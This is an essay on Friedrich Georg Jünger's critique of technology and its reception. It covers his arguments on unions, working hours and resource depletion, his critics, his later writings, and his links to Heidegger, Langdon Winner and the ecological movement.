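Jünger's discussion of trade unions shows both the strength of his method and what it leaves out. He starts with the hand weaver, whom the power loom has driven out of his trade and into a factory. There the weaver depends on his employer, whose terms he must accept, and on the machinery, which sets the order and pace of his work. Jünger accepts that complete freedom of contract left such workers in something like slavery and that the state eventually had to intervene.

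Jünger argues that unions free workers from their employer's whims but tie them more closely to the machine. A union organises people by trade and workplace and bargains over standard grades and hours, and a mechanised factory needs this kind of uniformity. By uniting, Jünger says, the workers "unwillingly fulfill a condition of technical progress". Their leaders then want to take over the factory rather than close it, because they believe their position would improve if they ran it themselves.

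This is a shrewd description of many unions. But Jünger also wrote that the state must sooner or later make organisation compulsory, and he wrote the first version in a country where it had done so. The Nazis had destroyed the free unions in May 1933 and replaced them with the German Labour Front, which included employers and could not strike. If all organisation is a form of submission to the apparatus, an association that workers set up to defend themselves hardly differs from one that a dictatorship set up to control them. Workers who had belonged to both would have found that hard to accept. They did depend on machines, but in 1939 their dependence on the dictatorship was worse.

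### Did machines create work?

The unions' success in winning shorter hours also complicates his first claim. Paul Lafargue, Marx's son-in-law, complained in *The Right to Be Lazy* that modern workshops were shutting up men, women and children for twelve and fourteen hours a day. The usual estimates for Germany put the industrial working week at around 65 hours in 1870, a little under 60 before the First World War and about 48 in the late 1930s. Eight hours became the normal working day by law in 1918. Output per head more than doubled between 1870 and the late 1930s, though by then rearmament was absorbing a large share of it.

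Jünger was wrong about leisure for the individual worker. It took strikes and a revolution to get the eight-hour day, but without the extra output from machines, shorter hours would have made workers poorer. Machines also did not simply move the work elsewhere, at least in the long run, since they later took over much of the digging and harvesting too.

His claim about total working hours holds up better. Germany had about 41 million people in 1871 and about 69 million in 1939, within smaller borders. Even if the same share of them worked, total hours rose by about a quarter, although the working week fell from 65 hours to 48. This is a weak criticism of technology, since a larger population does more of most things. He had a stronger case about the early factories, because British working hours seem to have risen for several decades before they fell. Hours were also rising again in the German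 arms industry while he was writing, so he had some reason to distrust promises of leisure.

Jünger's argument about wealth holds up better than his others if it is read as a point about accounting. Output figures include each ton of coal mined as income, usually without a deduction for the coal no longer in the ground. A household would make the same mistake if it sold its furniture and recorded the proceeds as wages. This does not show that industry creates no wealth, because people also turn coal into railways, hospitals and new knowledge. Jünger avoids this objection by distinguishing wealth as something one *is* from wealth as something one *has*, and ranking the first higher. Factories cannot produce the first kind, but factory owners had never claimed that they could.

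### Hermlin and Jaspers

The first German reviewers were mostly sceptical. The Communist poet Stephan Hermlin, who had spent most of the Nazi years in exile, called the book tragic in 1947. He predicted that later generations would leaf through it as the magnificently bleak product of an age in decay. Here Hermlin treats the book as a symptom of its time, without judging whether Jünger was right about coal.

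The philosopher Karl Jaspers made the more serious objection that Jünger had not got beyond his own period's reaction to war, and had mistaken that reaction for a necessity in the nature of technology. The American publisher encouraged readers to see the book as a reaction to war. Its blurb for *The failure of technology* described Jünger writing under a German sky black with enemy aircraft, among lava, ashes and smoke.

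Jünger's best answer to Jaspers is that he finished his first draft in the summer of 1939, before the war began and well before the heavy raids on German cities. Most of his examples also come from peacetime: Manchester in the age of steam, overworked farmland, whales, telephones, the sinking of the *Titanic*. He does recall Flanders, where he was wounded in 1917, but says the deaths there shocked him less than "the man-made transformations of whole landscapes". He saw the battlefield as an extreme case of what mining had already done to the land.

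But this answers only half of the charge. Jünger revised the text during the war, so the version Jaspers could read differed somewhat from the 1939 one. Jünger had also first encountered heavy industry in battle, which may well have taught him what to look for in a coalfield. Above all, his peacetime examples show that technology does harm, whereas Jaspers was objecting to the word "necessity". Jünger argues that nobody can steer technical progress because everyone competent to judge it is a specialist serving some technical organisation, and nobody independent has an overall view. The technician who perfects the motor car, for example, wants every adult to have one but never asks whether that would be sensible, because the question lies outside his field. If so, the problem is a shortage of people whose job is to ask, and a government or a town council could do something about that. Jünger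 had identified a serious failure of his time but had not shown that it was inevitable.

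## Writing and influence after 1945

Jünger was 47 when *Die Perfektion der Technik* finally went on sale in March 1946, and he lived for another 31 years, nearly all of them in Überlingen. Most of what he wrote there was poetry, fiction, memoirs and essays on subjects such as Nietzsche and the meaning of games, but he kept returning to technology.

### Poems, stories and Homer

According to Burger's history of the Überlingen literary prize, *Der Bodensee-Literaturpreis der Stadt Überlingen*, Jünger and his wife Citta lived from 1941 in a house on the town's lake promenade, where she ran a business called the Bunte Stube. Jünger won the prize, worth 1,000 marks, in 1955, the second year it was awarded. The town gave it only to living German-language writers whose work had to do with Lake Constance, so it reflects his local standing more than his national reputation.

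The jury singled out *Das Weinberghaus* ("The House in the Vineyard", 1947). One poem in it describes a house on a slope, sheltered from the north wind and lit by the sky and the glare off the water. The gate is always open, and rue stays green beside the steps all year. The poem is written in rhymed four-line stanzas and ends by wishing every guest bright days. The jury also cited Jünger's remark that the voice of water trains the ear like no other for the law of rhythmic recurrence.

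Jünger also wrote about machines in verse. Marchioni opens his thesis with four lines from a 1955 collection, in which Jünger mocks "machine man", a deadly serious creature who pokes his long nose into space and works out exact formulas for his own prison.

Citkowska-Kimla thinks highly of the stories Jünger collected in *Dalmatinische Nacht* (1950) and *Die Pfauen* (1952). His novel *Der erste Gang* (1954) follows a soldier on the eastern front of the First World War, although Jünger had fought in Flanders. His novel *Heinrich March*, which draws more directly on his own life, and his translation of the *Odyssey* (1981) were both published after his death.

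### The memoirs and the letters

Jünger published two memoirs, *Grüne Zweige* ("Green Branches", 1951) and *Spiegel der Jahre* ("Mirror of the Years", 1958). Citkowska-Kimla values them as a source on the family's difficult fortunes. They are less reliable on his nationalist past. In *Spiegel der Jahre* he linked his disillusionment with technology to the Nazi state, but his letter to Ernst of December 1931 shows that he disliked machines before the Nazis took power.

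The brothers' letters are the best check on such memories. The German Literature Archive at Marbach holds about 1,300 originals, according to *Annotated Edition of the Correspondence between Ernst and Friedrich Georg Jünger (1908–1977)*, a project page of the ZfL, the Berlin centre for literary research. The brothers travelled together, at times shared a house with their families, and discussed each other's writing in detail.

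After the Second World War the brothers began typing out their letters for an edition that never appeared, and many of the handwritten originals went missing in the process. Where only a typescript survives, scholars of the Weimar years cannot tell whether the brothers cut or softened a passage, and Ernst had already rewritten the politics of *Storm of Steel* more than once. The ZfL scheduled an annotated selection with Klett-Cotta for 2025/26, but it does not seem to have appeared yet. For now, most readers know the letters through Jörg Magenau's double biography of the brothers, *Brüder unterm Sternenzelt* (2012), which uses them as its main source.

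### Later essays on technology

Citkowska-Kimla reports that Jünger was surprised that people who had read his book on technology could still trust in a future built on machines. He thought technicians, like theologians, were dogmatists who could present a doctrine but not discuss it. A reader could make the same complaint about Jünger, who had presented the harm done by technology as inevitable and left little room for counter-examples.

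In *Maschine und Eigentum* ("Machine and Property", 1949), Jünger turned to ownership, a subject that followed from the earlier book. If capitalists and socialists run the same apparatus, as he believed, it is fair to ask what owning part of it means. A householder may own his lamps, but they are useless without a power station that other people control. Such dependence is older than machines, though. A farmer with a horse needed a blacksmith but was still considered the horse's owner.

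In *Gedächtnis und Erinnerung* (1957) Jünger distinguished two things that English usually calls memory. *Gedächtnis* holds what a person has learned, and *Erinnerung* holds what he has lived through. A teacher can give a pupil knowledge of irregular verbs, for example, but not the pupil's memories of childhood. The essay had some influence outside the criticism of technology. The literary scholar Aleida Assmann took up its distinction in *Erinnerungsräume* (1999), her study of cultural memory.

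The distinction resembles one Jünger had drawn in the technology book between two kinds of time. The philosopher Yamamoto (山本, 2021) explains it in *ハイデガーの技術批判へのF. G. ユンガーの関わりについて*, a Japanese study of Jünger's connection with Heidegger. Clock time is "dead time", in which every second is the same as the last. It runs alongside lived time, in which no two moments are alike. Jünger thought exact science impossible without dead time, because an experiment has to give the same result every time it is repeated. He concluded that the scientist could fairly be called a mechanic. His essay *Sprache und Kalkül* ("Language and Calculus", 1956) belongs to the same line of thought. In it he contrasted living language with a calculus, a system of signs that can be combined by fixed rules without regard to their meaning.

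Jünger's last book on the subject, *Die vollkommene Schöpfung* ("The Perfect Creation", 1969), has the subtitle "Nature or Natural Science?" German has two words for perfection. Jünger had used *Perfektion* for technology, and he kept *vollkommen*, which describes something whole that lacks nothing, for nature. The subtitle is harder to defend, because it presents nature and natural science as alternatives. By 1969 much of the best evidence of damage to nature came from scientists, such as the marine biologist Rachel Carson, who warned against pesticides in *Silent Spring* (1962).

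### Nietzsche and the eternal return

Jünger's *Nietzsche* appeared in 1949, from the same publisher as his books on technology. He approached Nietzsche through Hölderlin's poetry and Nietzsche's own analysis of the modern world, and concentrated on noble morality and the eternal return. He relied mainly on *The Birth of Tragedy*, *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* and *The Will to Power*. The last is a problematic source because editors compiled it from Nietzsche's notebooks after his mental collapse.

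Nietzsche introduced the eternal return as a thought experiment in which a demon tells you that you will have to live your life again, countless times, with every pain and pleasure in the same order. The question is whether you could want that. In his notebooks he also tried out a physical argument, that a finite quantity of force, given infinite time, must run through all its combinations and then start again. The sociologist Georg Simmel showed in 1907 that this does not follow. If three wheels on one axle turn at speeds in the proportion 1, 2 and 1/π, three marks that start in line, one on each wheel, will never all line up that way again.

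Armin Mohler, who made "Conservative Revolution" a standard term, found the idea of cyclical time in Friedrich Georg's interpretation of Nietzsche. He needed only the general idea, which he thought set the Conservative Revolution apart from every other movement. Christians and believers in progress both think of history as a line that leads to a goal. If history is a cycle instead, a collapse can begin a rebirth, and a conservative can welcome destruction because he expects whatever is permanent to return. This made sense of a name that otherwise looks contradictory.

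Mohler's definition works badly. Carl Schmitt was a Catholic, and many others on Mohler's list were practising Christians who could not have believed in an eternal return. Defining these writers by a philosophy of time also suited Mohler, who sympathised with them, because it made the demands for dictatorship they shared with the Nazis look less important.

In the 1920s Jünger could see recurrence as a promise of national rebirth. By 1949 he had detached it from politics, though he kept the aristocratic morality that went with it. In his poems, recurrence appears mostly in water and the seasons.

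Jünger's view that recurrence is noble in a lake is hard to reconcile with his criticism of it in the factory. In the technology book he had complained that an automatic machine repeats its task exactly, as a gramophone record always plays the same tune. Klages had argued that a mechanical beat repeats while a rhythm renews, and this distinction works for waves, since no two are quite alike. But it does not work for Nietzsche's eternal return, which, taken literally, is much more like the record than the lake, because Nietzsche's demon promises the same life again down to the last detail.

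### Heidegger

The publisher Klostermann writes on its page for the 2010 edition of *Die Perfektion der Technik* that Jünger's influence on Martin Heidegger's later philosophy of technology should not be underestimated. Heidegger is far more famous than Jünger, so the connection helps promote the book. Some independent evidence supports the claim, but less than the wording suggests.

Jünger and Heidegger met in 1942 because of the preparations to publish the technology book, according to the afterword to the 2018 Japanese translation, which Yamamoto cites. Yamamoto infers that Heidegger saw the draft. Jünger and his brother Ernst both later contributed to the volume for Heidegger's sixtieth birthday.

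Jünger's book came out early enough that it could have influenced Heidegger. Heidegger first presented his mature account of technology in four lectures in Bremen. The editor's introduction to Heidegger's *The Question Concerning Technology* (1993) dates them to 1 December 1949, three and a half years after Jünger's book was published. (Yamamoto dates them to 1947, which is still after the book.) Heidegger gave the lecture "The Question Concerning Technology" in Munich on 18 November 1953, according to Monoskop's *Martin Heidegger*, an online guide to his work. It was part of a series on the arts in the technical age, in which Jünger spoke on language.

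Yamamoto also finds striking parallels between their writings. Jünger observed that a machine's parts are interchangeable, and that the work done on it breaks up into equally interchangeable functions. Heidegger treated replaceability as a mark of human life under technology. Both contrasted the farmer who tends his land with mechanised agriculture, which Heidegger called a food industry. Both also used the word *Bestand* ("stock"), which became one of Heidegger's central terms and described how things appear when people regard them only as supplies waiting for use.

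That last parallel is weaker than it looks. *Bestand* is an ordinary German word for stock, and Jünger uses it in that sense in the passage Yamamoto quotes, where he says that a total war between equal enemies will exhaust all stocks. He worried that coal would run out, whereas Heidegger worried that people had come to see a seam of coal or a river only as a supply, and he would have had the same worry if the supply were endless.

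The resemblances may also have a common source. Blok (2011) notes in *An Indication of Being* that Heidegger said Ernst's description of the technical age in *The Worker* had greatly influenced the lecture of 1953. Friedrich Georg had adopted much of Ernst's account before turning it into an accusation, so Heidegger could have taken the idea of the worker as a replaceable type directly from Ernst. The passages on farming and the exhausted earth are better evidence of Friedrich Georg's influence, because they are more his own. But Heidegger had always written about peasants, and in manuscripts of 1936 to 1938, several years before he met Friedrich Georg, he was already attacking the modern urge to calculate and control everything.

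Yamamoto declines to argue about whether Jünger or Heidegger came first, and thinks it more important that both saw the same problem. That is sensible given the evidence, since Heidegger very probably knew Jünger's argument early, but nobody has shown that it changed what he wrote.

### Winner and the English-speaking readers

Jünger owes much of his place in English-language philosophy of technology to the American political theorist Langdon Winner. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) traces his interest in the subject to a speech he heard at Berkeley in December 1964, in which a student leader urged the crowd to put their bodies upon the gears of the machine. Winner wanted to know how people could come to feel ruled by things they had made.

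Part of Winner's answer was a theory he called technological politics. In this theory, the operating standards of large technical systems become rules that people must obey, and government becomes a matter of finding out what the systems need and supplying it. Winner attributed this view to Jünger, Spengler, Jaspers, the American historian Lewis Mumford, the Marxist philosopher Herbert Marcuse, the architectural historian Sigfried Giedion and the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. In a passage reproduced in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, he described them as "an identifiable tradition".

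Jünger, a former nationalist, is an odd name to find on a list with Marcuse, a hero of the student left, and Jaspers, one of Jünger's early critics. Their presence together suggests that the argument does not depend on the politics of the person making it. But Jünger is only one of seven names, and Winner set out to revise the theory as well as to pass it on. He ended by treating technology as a form of legislation. If a new system binds people as a law does, they can reasonably demand to debate it beforehand. Jünger had not looked for anyone who might do this, and Winner's proposal is a better answer to the problem than anything in *The Failure of Technology*.

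### The ecological movement and the biographers

The best-documented link between Jünger and the ecological movement is the journal *Scheidewege* ("Partings of the Ways"). He helped Max Himmelheber found it in 1971 and wrote for it until his death in 1977. Himmelheber was an engineer and businessman who had practical experience of using resources sparingly, having developed chipboard, which is made from wood waste. The journal outlived both men and was still published as a yearbook "for sceptical thinking" in 2014, when Soentgen's *Ökologischer Pluralismus* ("Ecological Pluralism") appeared in it.

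This connects Jünger with a small circle of ecological writers, but it does not show that he had readers among the farmers and students who occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl, near Freiburg, in 1975. Most larger claims about him are comparisons that others made later. The sociologist Stefan Breuer, whom Yamamoto cites, admired the astonishing breadth of a book that anticipated the modern debate on ecology. Marchioni finds in it several central themes of 1970s political ecology. These comparisons are well founded, because Jünger's account of *Raubbau* comes close to later warnings about finite resources, but the similarity does not show that he influenced those who came after him.

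Marchioni also compares Jünger with those who fear that artificial intelligence will escape human control. He contrasts them with the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who argues that even machines that learn still depend on purposes set by people. The comparison with Jünger is only partly apt, because he thought that machines ruled people through timetables and habits, and that even an ordinary clock could do this.

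According to Klostermann, the book faded from wider view because ecology became a "left-wing" subject in the 1970s. This is probably part of the reason, but one of the decade's most successful German books on the environment, *Ein Planet wird geplündert* ("A Planet Is Plundered", 1975), was by Herbert Gruhl, a Christian Democrat member of parliament. Jünger's approach may have been the greater obstacle. Campaigners needed alternatives, as well as measurements to prove in court what a power station would do to a river. Jünger had left the remedies to inventors and then asked readers to choose between nature and natural science.

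Both of Jünger's recent biographers want to revive interest in him. Magenau, a former editor at the left-wing newspaper *taz*, presents him as a forerunner of the ecological movement. Sebastian Hammelehle summarizes this as "first storms of steel, then acid rain" in a headline in his review, which Friedrich posted in extract as *SPIEGEL-Rezension zur Biographie der Brüder Jünger*. But acid rain became a national concern in Germany only after Jünger's death. Magenau tells the brothers' lives out of order and says that biographies are always fictional, even when nothing in them is invented. His remark is a reason for caution about accounts in which Jünger moves smoothly from war to ecology.

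Another reviewer of the book, Scheller (2013), writes in *Ein Buch über Ernst und Friedrich Georg Jünger* that Ernst became as famous as a writer can be, while Friedrich Georg had few readers for his poems and made his name only with the technology book.

Andreas Geyer, who published a study of Jünger's life and work in 2007, wrote the afterword to the book's 2010 edition. According to Marchioni's summary, Geyer places the book in a long German argument about technology that began with the Romantics and grew heated before the First World War. The publisher says the afterword demonstrates the book's originality, but the history Geyer describes makes that harder to argue, since Klages had already described the withering of the earth in 1913. Jünger's most distinctive contribution was probably to ask what industry had used up before counting what it had produced.
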